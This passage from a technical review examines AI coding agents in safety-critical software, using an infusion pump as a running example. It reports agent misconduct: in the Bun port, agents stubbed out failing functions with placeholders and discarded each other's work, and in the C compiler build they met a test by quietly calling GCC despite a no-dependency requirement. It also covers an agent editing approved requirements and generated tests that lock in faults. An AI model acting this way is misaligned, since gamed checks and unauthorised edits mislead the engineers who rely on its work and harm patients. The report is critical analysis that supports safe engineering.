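McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it, so somebody should repeat the experiment before a team relies on the exact rate. The sessions were also short, each answering a single request, but they show that an agent can stop following a rule well before a conversation gets long.

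The study has limited evidence on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which complied in 82.0% of functions, compared with 54.9% for Opus 4.6 under the same context file. But Opus 4.7 ran in a later version of Claude Code that lets the model reason for longer by default, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. In 18 of 100 trials, Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code. The study counted those trials separately, and in a safety project a question may well be the right response.

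McMillan also placed a contradictory rule in a second file, which made no measurable difference to compliance (63.7% without it and 64.1% with it). Removing contradictions may therefore help less than Huang and colleagues' tests of direct conflicts suggest, although it still makes the rules easier for people to read.

### Code that gets worse as the agent extends it

Following coding standards poses a different problem in long projects, because each change builds on the code left by the one before. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and had to extend its own earlier program without seeing the hidden tests or any conversation from earlier stages.

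The researchers measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions that are already too complex. They used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions plus one. The pump's `air_check` has two conditions, so its complexity is 3. They weighted each function by its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions whose complexity exceeds 10.

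For example, `air_check` has nine lines and a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. A function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20 has a weight of 200. In a program with only these two functions, erosion would be 200/209, or 96%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding near-identical branches for new options. Verbosity also rose in 75.5% of runs, measured as the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

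In a project that limits function complexity, this would produce a growing number of violations. At Level A, every extra decision in a function also adds cases that the tests must cover to reach MC/DC and paths that reviewers must follow.

In 473 open-source Python projects by human programmers, average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Erosion rose in 53% of those projects and grew about a fifth as fast per step as in the agents' code. But a step in the human projects was one of up to 30 sampled commits, which may be small fixes, while each of the agents' steps changed the specification. The human projects were also established programs rather than new ones. Agents probably let structure decay faster than people do, but perhaps not five times faster.

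Newer models have not improved uniformly. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. GPT 5.5 did best on correctness, but it passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at only 14.8% of stages. No agent completed a whole problem without an error.

Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which follows the real development history of software, overall scores fell from more than 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when agents worked through them in sequence. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) concludes that tests which start each task from developers' code overstate what agents can sustain on their own. A company that tries out an agent on well-kept code is also giving it this easier kind of test.

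### Why compliance falls

These tests show a decline more clearly than its causes. Four causes are plausible, and more than one may operate in the same session.

One possible explanation is that the project's rules make up a shrinking part of the context, which may hold hundreds of tool results after a few hours. The decline over turns that Wen and colleagues found fits this explanation, but McMillan's early omissions do not fit it well because little had accumulated by the fourth function. Making the context file 20 times longer also had no detectable effect in McMillan's sessions, though that added at most 500 lines of rules, which is small compared with what a long session accumulates.

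An agent may go back to an old rule after a new one has replaced it, if the old rule is still in its context. Suppose an engineer tells the pump agent on Monday to write bubble volumes in microlitres, and on Wednesday to use nanolitres from now on. If the agent goes back to microlitres in a later file, that would be another dangerous mix-up of units. Wen and colleagues found that agents followed replacement rules less often than newly added ones, and they suspect that the old rules interfere.

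Information also gets lost when the harness shortens the context or a session ends. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), long sessions need this shortening, which is called compaction. A rule given only in a message may be lost in compaction, whereas Claude Code rereads the main context file afterward. This may partly explain why rules in context files held up better over time than rules in messages. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long sessions at points before and after compaction and found that even leading models could drift from their usual way of responding. In some models, greater drift was correlated with weaker compliance with the agreed interfaces between parts of a program, but this doesn't show that the drift caused the lapses.

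Finally, an agent may copy patterns from existing code, because its output depends on the text in its context and most of that text is existing code. If `air_check` already contains three early returns, the agent may add a fourth to match. The experiment by Orlanski and colleagues supports this explanation. Each stage started with the code and other saved files but without the earlier conversation, so crowding from old messages can't account for that decay. However, an agent might also add a branch because that is quicker than reorganising a function, rather than because it is copying.

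### The port of Bun to Rust

In two large builds, agents worked at this scale with strong tests to check their work. The first was a translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its original version had 535,496 lines in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to release memory correctly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The work took 11 days in May 2026, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so his account is not independent.

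He began by writing down the rules. One file described how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and another recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Agents tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the writing agent's reasoning. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

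Several things went wrong that better tests of Bun would not have prevented. Agents that shared one copy of the repository ran commands that set aside or discarded each other's work, and Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Agents told to make the code compile replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that the problem stopped within hours. Some tests used so much memory and disk space that he had the operating system enforce limits instead of asking the agents to be careful, but the machine still crashed several times.

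The main safeguard was an existing test suite written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test both the old and new versions. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version once the suite passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked himself that the tests were actually running. Sumner says Claude Code now runs on the port. This is consistent with a finding by Willison (2026), a programmer who found a then-unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

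The test suite checked how Bun behaves when it runs, but it could not enforce the translation rules, since a function can pass every test and still break them. Enforcing those rules was left to the reviewing agents, which used the same model as the agent that wrote the code, and to Sumner, who monitored their output and read the rule files. The Rust compiler enforced some memory rules, but only in code that didn't opt out of its checks. One fault that a reviewing agent caught had compiled without error and would have freed the same memory twice.

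### A C compiler by 16 agents

Carlini, who also works for Anthropic, describes the second build in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch, producing 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

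Because each session started afresh, agents were told to keep detailed notes on the state of the work and update them often. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by saving a file with the task's name, and the version control system rejected any second claim.

Near the end, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini responded by adding a build server and stricter checks on each commit to stop changes from breaking working code. This helped the agents test their changes, but he writes that new features and fixes still often broke something, even though he tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations. He reports no comparison with a run that had these checks from the first day, so it is hard to say whether starting with them would have worked better.

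The tests also allowed a shortcut. Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies. To start Linux on one type of processor, the compiler has to produce a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version came to more than 60. The finished compiler therefore calls GCC, an established compiler, for that part. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would still pass. In a safety project, this would be an unmet requirement that someone would have to find by comparing the requirements with the code.

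Opinions of the code are fairly good. Carlini calls its quality reasonable but well below an expert's, and he assigned one agent just to merge duplicated code. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who has worked on several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

| Requirement | Bun | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Existing test suite, run on six platforms | Existing compiler tests and real programs |
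| New changes do not break old features | The whole suite had to pass before the merge | Stricter checks on each commit, added near the end |
| Rules about how to write the code | Reviewing agents, and the Rust compiler for some memory errors | Agents assigned to duplication and design |
| Every requirement has code, and all code has a requirement | Outside the scope of the tests | Outside the scope of the tests |
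| Someone other than the author verified the code | Separate sessions of the same model | Tests and programs written by other people |

Both projects also had a trusted version to compare with, which a new safety project usually lacks. Bun had its own earlier version, and the C compiler had GCC. Carlini had a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so that a failure could be traced to the files responsible. A new infusion pump has no such reference, so its tests have to come from requirements and will be only as complete as their writers make them. The success of these builds is therefore better evidence for using agents to port or replace well-tested software than for using them to write a new safety function.

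### Keeping rules in force

For rules that an agent forgets partway through a task, McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule to the model during the session, along with checks on the finished code, but he did not test them. The closest evidence is an experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a single message naming a broken rule led agents to correct nearly every skipped check. Because that message came after a failure, the experiment gives more support to a hook that reports an actual violation than to one that repeats the whole list of rules before every edit. Repeating the whole list also takes up space in the context.

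Starting a new session for each task clears out old messages and rules that have since been replaced. This probably helps when the context is crowded, but neither Wen and colleagues nor McMillan compared one long session with several short ones on the same work. New sessions don't stop code from decaying. In Orlanski and colleagues' test, the code decayed even though the agents started afresh at every stage. New sessions also work only with good notes.

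There is more direct evidence for keeping rules in the context file. In 30 of their projects, Wen and colleagues moved the same rules from the context file to the system prompt or the opening message. Compliance was usually best when the rules stayed in the context file. When the pump engineer switches from microlitres to nanolitres, it is safest to replace the old wording in that file and start a new session, rather than announce the change in a message. The researchers never changed the context file during a project, so this advice goes a little beyond what they tested.

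Notes on the state of the work need the same care. A file that lists finished tasks, open problems and failed approaches lets the next session continue, as it did for the C compiler. But an agent writes those notes, and a wrong entry such as "air detector tests complete" will mislead later sessions. The team can have the build server write the test results into the file, so the agent records only its plans and reasons.

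Written advice about code quality helps at the start but doesn't stop the decline. When Orlanski and colleagues gave agents a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, average erosion with GPT 5.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Quality still got worse from stage to stage in two of the three models tested and improved in the third, GPT 5.4.

A complexity limit enforced by the build can catch violations that instructions in the prompt fail to prevent. From the first day, the pump project could have its static analyser check every commit and reject any function with a complexity above 10. Agents may meet the limit by splitting a function at an arbitrary point, so a reviewer should check how they met it. Plotting the average complexity each week would also help, because a program can grow steadily more complex for months while every function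 stays within the limit.

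## Requirements, traceability and tests

A new infusion pump project starts without a test suite, unlike the Bun port and the C compiler. Its team has to write requirements, build code from them and derive tests that show the code meets them. Agents can draft all three, but most of the evidence on how well they do it comes from ordinary software. A few studies cover aircraft requirements and embedded code.

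### One requirement from start to finish

AIR-1 stops the pump motor when the detector finds air. The pump also needs a rule for starting, and an agent might draft this high-level requirement:

*AIR-2: The software shall start the pump motor when the line is clear of air and a nurse presses start or a programmed dose is due.*

The team intended the sentence to mean that the line must be clear before either a nurse or the schedule can start the motor. But it could also mean that the line must be clear only when a nurse presses start, in which case a scheduled dose would start the motor even with air in the line.

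As Umer describes DO-178C, high-level requirements define what the software does without prescribing how, and low-level requirements give the detailed logic. The correct low-level requirement would be:

*AIR-2.1: `start_allowed` shall return true if `line_clear` is true and at least one of `start_pressed` and `dose_due` is true. Otherwise it shall return false.*

The code follows directly:

```c
/* Implements AIR-2.1 */
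bool start_allowed(bool line_clear, bool start_pressed, bool dose_due)
{
    return line_clear && (start_pressed || dose_due);
}
```

The team then tests the function, and a coverage tool records which parts of the code ran during the tests. An agent can make a mistake at any of these steps, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

| Item | Possible mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
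| High-level requirement | Two readings, or a missing condition | Someone questions the wording, or the finished pump misbehaves |
| Low-level requirement | The wrong reading | A reviewer compares it with the intent of AIR-2 |
| Code | Missing brackets | A reviewer compares it with AIR-2.1, or a test from the requirement fails |
| Trace link | Points to the wrong item | A script finds links to nothing, but only a reader finds a plausible wrong link |
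| Test | Wrong expected result | It fails on correct code, or passes on wrong code without any sign |
| Coverage record | A high figure from tests that check little | A reader examines the tests, because the figure looks normal |

### Requirements written by agents

Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, write requirements from the code of a messaging program and a student project. Researchers with experience in requirements engineering judged the results. Of the requirements that were supposed to be sound, 24.5% had a flaw, such as an ambiguous phrase or several behaviours in one sentence. This figure depends heavily on what counts as a flaw, because the list included negative statements and absolute words such as "never", which safety requirements often need. Agreement between the judges was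 fair at best, so a single reviewer is not a reliable filter for an agent's requirements.

As a control, the model also had to write requirements that the code did not implement. The judges found that the code already implemented 73.8% of those without flaws. An agent's list of missing features therefore needs checking too.

Writing requirements from code is also the wrong order for a new safety function, whose requirements should come first. If the start logic is wrong, the agent will write a requirement that describes the wrong logic, and a reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree.

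Agents may also change a requirement to fit their work. *Generative AI for Rigorous Digital Engineering*, from the research company Galois, describes an experiment in which the company's agent system received new requirements, updated a program and wrote tests. When a test run exposed an inconsistency, the system corrected its mistake and carried the change back to the requirements. Galois presents this as a success but says that results are inconsistent and that an expert still has to review them. In a certified project, changing the requirements this way would bypass change control. When code and requirement disagree, an engineer has to decide which is wrong, so the agent should not be able to edit approved requirements.

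Restricting how requirements are written can prevent ambiguities like the one in AIR-2. Zrelli's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software* (2025), defines a controlled form of English for aircraft requirements and describes a program that checks sentences against its rules. Zrelli also trained language models to translate requirements into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold as a system runs. The thesis reports accurate translations, scored by whether each formula matched a reference exactly or was logically equivalent to it. Even a perfect score would show only that the formulas match the requirements as written, and those requirements could still be wrong.

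Finding errors of that kind requires checking what the requirements allow. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* did this for an unmanned aircraft, using Alloy, a modelling language whose tool searches for counterexamples. The analysis exposed gaps in two requirements. The revised versions require an avoidance manoeuvre for every detected threat unless a more urgent threat takes priority.

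### Trace links

A trace link is easiest to record when the item it points to is being created. Test-writing tools built entirely on language models usually don't record links between tests and requirements. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, found none that did, and found that older tools that record these links need requirements written to a template. Recovering the links afterwards is difficult when requirements are informal. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) reports that the usual methods need either requirements and tests that share a vocabulary or labelled examples to learn from.

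In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents create trace links as they work. An engineer first writes a structured model of the requirements by hand. Agents then generate further models of the system and its behaviour in several phases. In each phase, one agent drafts the models, another checks them, and a third writes the trace links. Each link stores the version and location of the items it connects, so a program can list everything affected when a requirement changes.

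The researchers tried this on an underwater robot with three language models. The group of agents reliably produced more correctly formed models than a single agent did, but whether the meaning was also more accurate depended on the language model. In a study with six participants, the method cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15. Accuracy of meaning matters most in a safety project, and the method improved it least reliably. One reason may be that all the agents share one conversation, so the checking agent sees the drafting agent's reasoning and may accept it.

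Fixed rules can do some of this work without a language model. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Safety-Critical Systems*, another Polytechnique Montréal thesis, Amaral Misson (2024) uses fixed transformation rules to generate a software architecture from modelled DO-178C requirements. Such a rule can also record which requirement led to each component, and an engineer can test the rule once instead of checking every link.

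A limited search found no error rate for trace links written by a current coding agent. A team can estimate the rate for its own agent by having an engineer check the links for a random sample of requirements. The sample should include requirements that have no link, because a missing link is as serious as a wrong one.

### MC/DC with three conditions

At Level A, tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage. `start_allowed` contains one decision, A and (B or C), where A means the line is clear, B means a nurse has pressed start, and C means a programmed dose is due. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) explains that tests must show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome. In the strictest form of the criterion, each condition needs two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes.

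In the decision "A and (B or C)", B can affect the outcome only when A is true and C is false. If A is false, the decision is false regardless of B, and if C is true, "B or C" is already true. Showing B's effect therefore requires two tests with A true and C false, one with B true and the other with B false.

By the same reasoning, C can matter only when A is true and B is false. One of its two tests is the one with only A true, which B also needs. B and C together need three tests, and A is true in all of them. To show the effect of A, a fourth test has to make A false while matching an earlier test in B and C. Four tests are therefore both necessary and sufficient:

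| Test | A: line clear | B: nurse pressed start | C: dose due | Motor may start | Condition shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes | A with test 2, B with test 3 |
| 2 | False | True | False | No | A with test 1 |
| 3 | True | False | False | No | B with test 1, C with test 4 |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes | C with test 3 |

In this form, a decision with *N* conditions needs at least *N* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ᴺ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. A looser form, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change between the two tests if those changes cannot affect the outcome.

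An agent can work out such a set of tests, and a conventional tool can check whether the set reaches the required coverage and identify any missing pair.

### Full coverage of the wrong code

Suppose the agent had followed the other reading of AIR-2 and returned `line_clear && start_pressed || dose_due`. The C language groups the `&&` first, so a programmed dose would start the motor even with air in the line. This version passes all four tests in the table, and the tests still achieve full MC/DC on it. It differs from the intended logic only when A is false and C is true, and none of the four tests has that combination.

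Changing test 2 to make A and B false and C true would still satisfy the criterion on the correct code. The new test pairs with test 4 and would expose the error. Two sets of tests can therefore have the same coverage figure while only one detects a dangerous mistake. MISRA C has an advisory rule that asks for brackets here, but an agent can satisfy it by bracketing the wrong pair.

The problem is worse if an agent derives the tests from the code. The agent would see that a due dose makes the function return true, and might write a test that expects the motor to start with air in the line. It could test all eight combinations, and every test would pass. If an engineer later corrected the brackets, tests would fail and the correction would look like a mistake.

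In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often LLM-generated tests enforce a fault instead of revealing it. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects, keeping only faults that the existing tests missed but some test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before and after each faulty change and had it write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

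In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises that error.

Most test generators would also discard the few tests that reveal a fault, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history the researchers followed. A larger model might do better than Haiku 4.5, but no model can reliably infer the intended behaviour from faulty code alone.

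Under DO-178C, teams derive tests from requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests cover. If some code is left unexercised, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose, and the team has to find out which. An agent told to raise coverage to 100% can write tests for the remaining lines straight from the code, which removes the coverage gap that would have alerted the team to the problem.

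### Tests written from requirements

Many methods for generating tests still start from the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 methods that use a language model to produce expected results. The model received the code of the function under test in 60% of them and a specification in 30%.

Models can write expected test results without seeing the code if the requirement is clear. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models did this for ten real bugs using only the requirements, and their answers agreed more with the requirement than with the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement from the bug's correction, so it covered exactly the behaviour in question, which real requirements seldom do.

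In the largest recent study of agents working from ordinary requirements, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with a test written by the project's developers. Agents wrote their own test for each requirement, given its text, the relevant function names and the project without the code that implements it. The researchers ran each agent's test on the real program, then on copies with small planted faults. They counted a test as adequate if it passed on the real program and caught every fault that the developers' test caught.

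The best of eight configurations wrote passing tests for 82.8% of the requirements but adequate tests for only 33.8%. A team that checked only whether tests ran and passed would have accepted inadequate tests for the other 49%. The standard is strict, since a test fails if it misses a single fault, and a developer's test may check details that the requirement doesn't mention. Even so, these were current agents, and with OpenAI's Codex, moving from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Sol multiplied the cost by about 29 but raised the share of adequate tests only from 28.3% to 31.3%.

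Ambiguous or incomplete requirements were a bigger obstacle. Of the tests that passed but were inadequate, 90% to 99% fell short where the requirement left the starting conditions ambiguous or did not state the expected outcome. The same weakness appears in *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), where agents wrote tests for 101 web applications and covered 88.9% of the reference cases. Many of the missed cases involved details missing from the requirements, such as a confirmation message.

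Evidence from embedded C is thinner. *EmbC-Test* (Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test generator in use at Hydac Software. For each requirement, it finds related code and earlier tests and gives them to a language model. Of the generated tests, 84.5% passed when run, compared with 50.5% when the model received no project material. Two experts accepted 38.9% of the tests from the best configuration unchanged, wanted changes to 55.6% and rejected 5.6%. Those percentages match 7, 10 and 1 out of 18, so the sample was probably very small.

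Harnot and colleagues estimate that producing tests for 57 requirements would take 19.2 hours with a generator, including corrections, instead of 57 hours by hand. But the generated tests covered at most 43% of branches, while the manual tests, which people had refined for months, covered 76%. The generator also draws on the source code, so its tests can repeat a mistake in the code. It is reasonable to use the generator for drafts if an engineer checks every expected result against the requirement. Without that check, the team would have to qualify the generator.

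### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The independence rule is meant to prevent the same misreading of AIR-2 from appearing in both the code and the tests. It is less effective the more often separate authors make the same mistake.

The classic evidence comes from an experiment on N-version programming that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Voting works best if the versions fail independently. Suppose each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will fail on about one input in a million. If both contain the same misreading of the requirements, they may fail together on one in a thousand, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

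*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the original experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who had no contact with each other, each wrote a program from the same specification for a missile-launch decision. The programs had to check 15 geometric conditions on radar points and use a good deal of logic to combine the results. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

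The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations. Without copying from one another, the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made similar mistakes there.

### Shared errors between language models

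Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran these on a million random inputs.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so the agents were often good at the task. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The pattern is clearer within each language. When Python, Rust and Pascal are taken separately, programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with predictions of 24, 5 and 3 respectively.

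Most of the failing programs had trouble with the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the first circle can be much larger than the second. This was a mistake in the programs, but two other conditions failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

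Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, mostly because the other programs outvoted the one very poor program. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

That experiment used one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt. In 65.9% of pairs, the solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The overlap was greater on edge cases such as the largest allowed input, and safety tests concentrate on such boundary values.

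The researchers also calculated how much of the benefit of independence voting actually delivered:

| Source of three programs | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Most of these models are a year or more behind current ones, and contest problems are small and precisely worded. Requirements in a real project are usually vaguer, which gives models more chances to misread them in the same way.

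### Making the tests more independent

On these figures, it is worth having a different model write the tests, because mixing models captured noticeably more of the possible gain, though still less than half. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, there were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed on some inputs, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Some pairs of models share far fewer failures than others, so a team should test pairs on its own kind of code before choosing one.

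Another proposal is to have the same model write the tests in a separate session. Nogueira and colleagues' results for a single model show that this adds little independence. The model generated each of those programs separately, yet the gain was only about a quarter of what was possible. A separate session does help in another way if the agent cannot see the code, because it then can't copy its expected results from a faulty function. The harness should therefore give the agent only the requirement and the function's interface.

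The same applies to an agent that reviews tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes methods in which one agent writes the expected results and another reviews them. In one of these methods, the reviewer compares the expected results with the specification, which gives it something to check against besides the first agent's opinion.

The most convincing option is a human-written test basis, in which an engineer decides the cases and expected results and an agent turns them into test code. Knight and Leveson's programmers were people, so using a human author doesn't rule out a shared misreading. The engineer should therefore know what the requirement is for and write the expected results before seeing any code. Neither Ron and colleagues nor Nogueira and colleagues tested this arrangement, but it addresses the ambiguous wording behind some of the shared failures.

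For AIR-2, the engineer would fill in a table with the eight combinations of line, nurse and dose. On one reading, the motor must not start in any of the four rows where the line is not clear, but on the other, it may start in two of them. The engineer would notice this ambiguity while filling in the table, and could rewrite AIR-2 before an agent wrote any code.

Doing this by hand for thousands of requirements would take a long time, so a team could reserve it for functions whose failure can cause serious harm. For the other requirements, two different models could each fill in the table from the requirement's text, and an engineer would settle every row where they differ. Both models may misread a requirement the same way, so an engineer should also check a sample of the tables where they agree.

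## Proving the code correct

A test checks a function only on the inputs someone chose, and the four MC/DC tests of the pump's start logic missed the dangerous input. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets a written specification for every possible input. A program called a prover checks whether the argument holds.

Engineers have proved software correct for decades, but mostly in small, critical pieces, because the work took so much expert time. AI agents can now do much of this work. Most of the evidence comes from security software such as encryption, with a few small studies of robot controllers.

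### A contract for the pump's dose limit

Suppose the infusion pump may deliver at most 10,000 microlitres (10 millilitres) in an hour:

*DOSE-1: The software shall deliver a requested dose in full if the hour's total stays within the limit. Otherwise it shall deliver only as much as the limit allows.*

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada that leaves out features a prover cannot analyse. A SPARK programmer can attach a contract to a function:

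```ada
Limit : constant := 10_000;          --  microlitres per hour
subtype Volume is Integer range 0 .. 1_000_000;

function Allowed_Dose (Requested, Given : Volume) return Volume
  with Pre  => Given <= Limit,
       Post => Allowed_Dose'Result <= Requested
               and then Given + Allowed_Dose'Result <= Limit
               and then (Allowed_Dose'Result = Requested
                         or else Given + Allowed_Dose'Result = Limit);
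```

`Given` is the volume the patient has already received this hour. The line after `Pre` is the precondition, which every caller must guarantee. The lines after `Post` are the postcondition, which the function must guarantee in return. The postcondition has three parts: the dose is never larger than the request, it never takes the total over the limit, and it is smaller than the request only if the total then reaches the limit exactly.

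The code itself is short:

```ada
function Allowed_Dose (Requested, Given : Volume) return Volume is
begin
   if Requested <= Limit - Given then
      return Requested;
   else
      return Limit - Given;
   end if;
end Allowed_Dose;
```

SPARK's prover, GNATprove, turns the contract and the code into proof obligations, separate statements that must all be true, and passes them to automatic solvers. On the first path, the function returns the request, and the `if` condition guarantees that the total stays within the limit. On the second path, the total is exactly the limit, and the dose is smaller than the request because the condition was false. The prover must also show that the result is a valid `Volume`, which cannot be negative. This follows from the precondition, and GNATprove accepts the function.

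Without the precondition, GNATprove would reject the same code, because `Given` could be 12,000 and the function would then calculate a dose of −2,000. Provers can often report a counterexample like this one, which gives an agent a specific error to fix.

Loops need more help, because the prover cannot follow every repetition separately. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches it. This function adds up the doses from the last 60 minutes:

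```ada
subtype Minute_Dose is Integer range 0 .. 500;
type Dose_Log is array (1 .. 60) of Minute_Dose;

function Hour_Total (Doses : Dose_Log) return Volume
  with Post => Hour_Total'Result <= 30_000
is
   Total : Volume := 0;
begin
   for M in Doses'Range loop
      Total := Total + Doses (M);
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Total <= 500 * M);
   end loop;
   return Total;
end Hour_Total;
```

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that a prover has to show that a loop invariant holds at the start, that each repetition preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Here the total is at most 500 after the first minute. Each further minute adds at most 500, so after 60 minutes the total is at most 30,000.

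This proof shows that the total cannot overflow, but not that the function adds correctly. A version that always returned zero would also pass. Absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, is a much weaker property than functional correctness, which means that the function computes what it should. Many reports of "verified" software refer only to the absence of run-time errors.

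GNATprove accepts both functions separately, but it would reject a program that passes the result of `Hour_Total` straight to `Allowed_Dose`, because the contract for `Hour_Total` guarantees a total of at most 30,000 and the one for `Allowed_Dose` requires at most 10,000. The calling code has to check the total first and raise an alarm if it is already too high.

### A contract that is too weak

An agent might write only the middle part of the postcondition, `Given + Allowed_Dose'Result <= Limit`, which looks like the safety requirement. GNATprove would accept the correct code, but it would also accept a function whose only statement is `return Limit - Given;`. A nurse who requests 100 microlitres at the start of the hour would then give the patient 10,000. A function that always returns zero would also pass, and the pump would never deliver any medicine.

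An engineer can reuse a few expected results from the tests to reveal that a contract is too weak. For example, the engineer could add the line `pragma Assert (Allowed_Dose (100, 0) = 100);` to a test program. GNATprove analyses a call using the function's contract, not its code, so it can prove this line from the full contract but not from the weak one. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses test cases this way in Dafny, another language with a built-in prover, and finds them effective at revealing incomplete postconditions.

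An engineer can also try the contract on code that is known to be wrong. If GNATprove accepts `return Limit - Given;`, for example, the contract needs another condition. Google DeepMind did something similar when its agents proved parts of the encryption behind the messaging app Signal. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the proof failed, as it should, on older versions with known vulnerabilities.

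Neither check detects a requirement that differs from what its writer intended. For example, DOSE-1 does not define "the hour". If the programmer resets the total to zero at the start of each clock hour, a patient could receive 10 millilitres at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:00, and every proof would still succeed.

### The case for letting a prover decide

An agent that has stopped following a rule after 20 functions, or that copies a bad pattern from old code, can still produce a plausible change. A prover's result does not depend on who wrote the code or how long the session has lasted. If the prover runs on the build server after every change, the server rejects any unproved change, and the agent's habits mostly affect how many attempts it needs.

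The prover also works differently from a language model, so it tends not to make the same mistakes as the agent. A second model used as a reviewer offers less protection, since models often fail on the same inputs. When a proof fails, the team knows which function to look at, so an agent that fails to prove one function in ten is much easier to manage than one that silently breaks one coding rule in ten.

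A proof covers only the properties in the contracts. Somebody other than the agent has to approve those contracts, and the agent must not be able to exempt code from the prover. A large project from this year shows how far the approach can go and what happens where those conditions aren't fully met.

### Security software written and proved by agents

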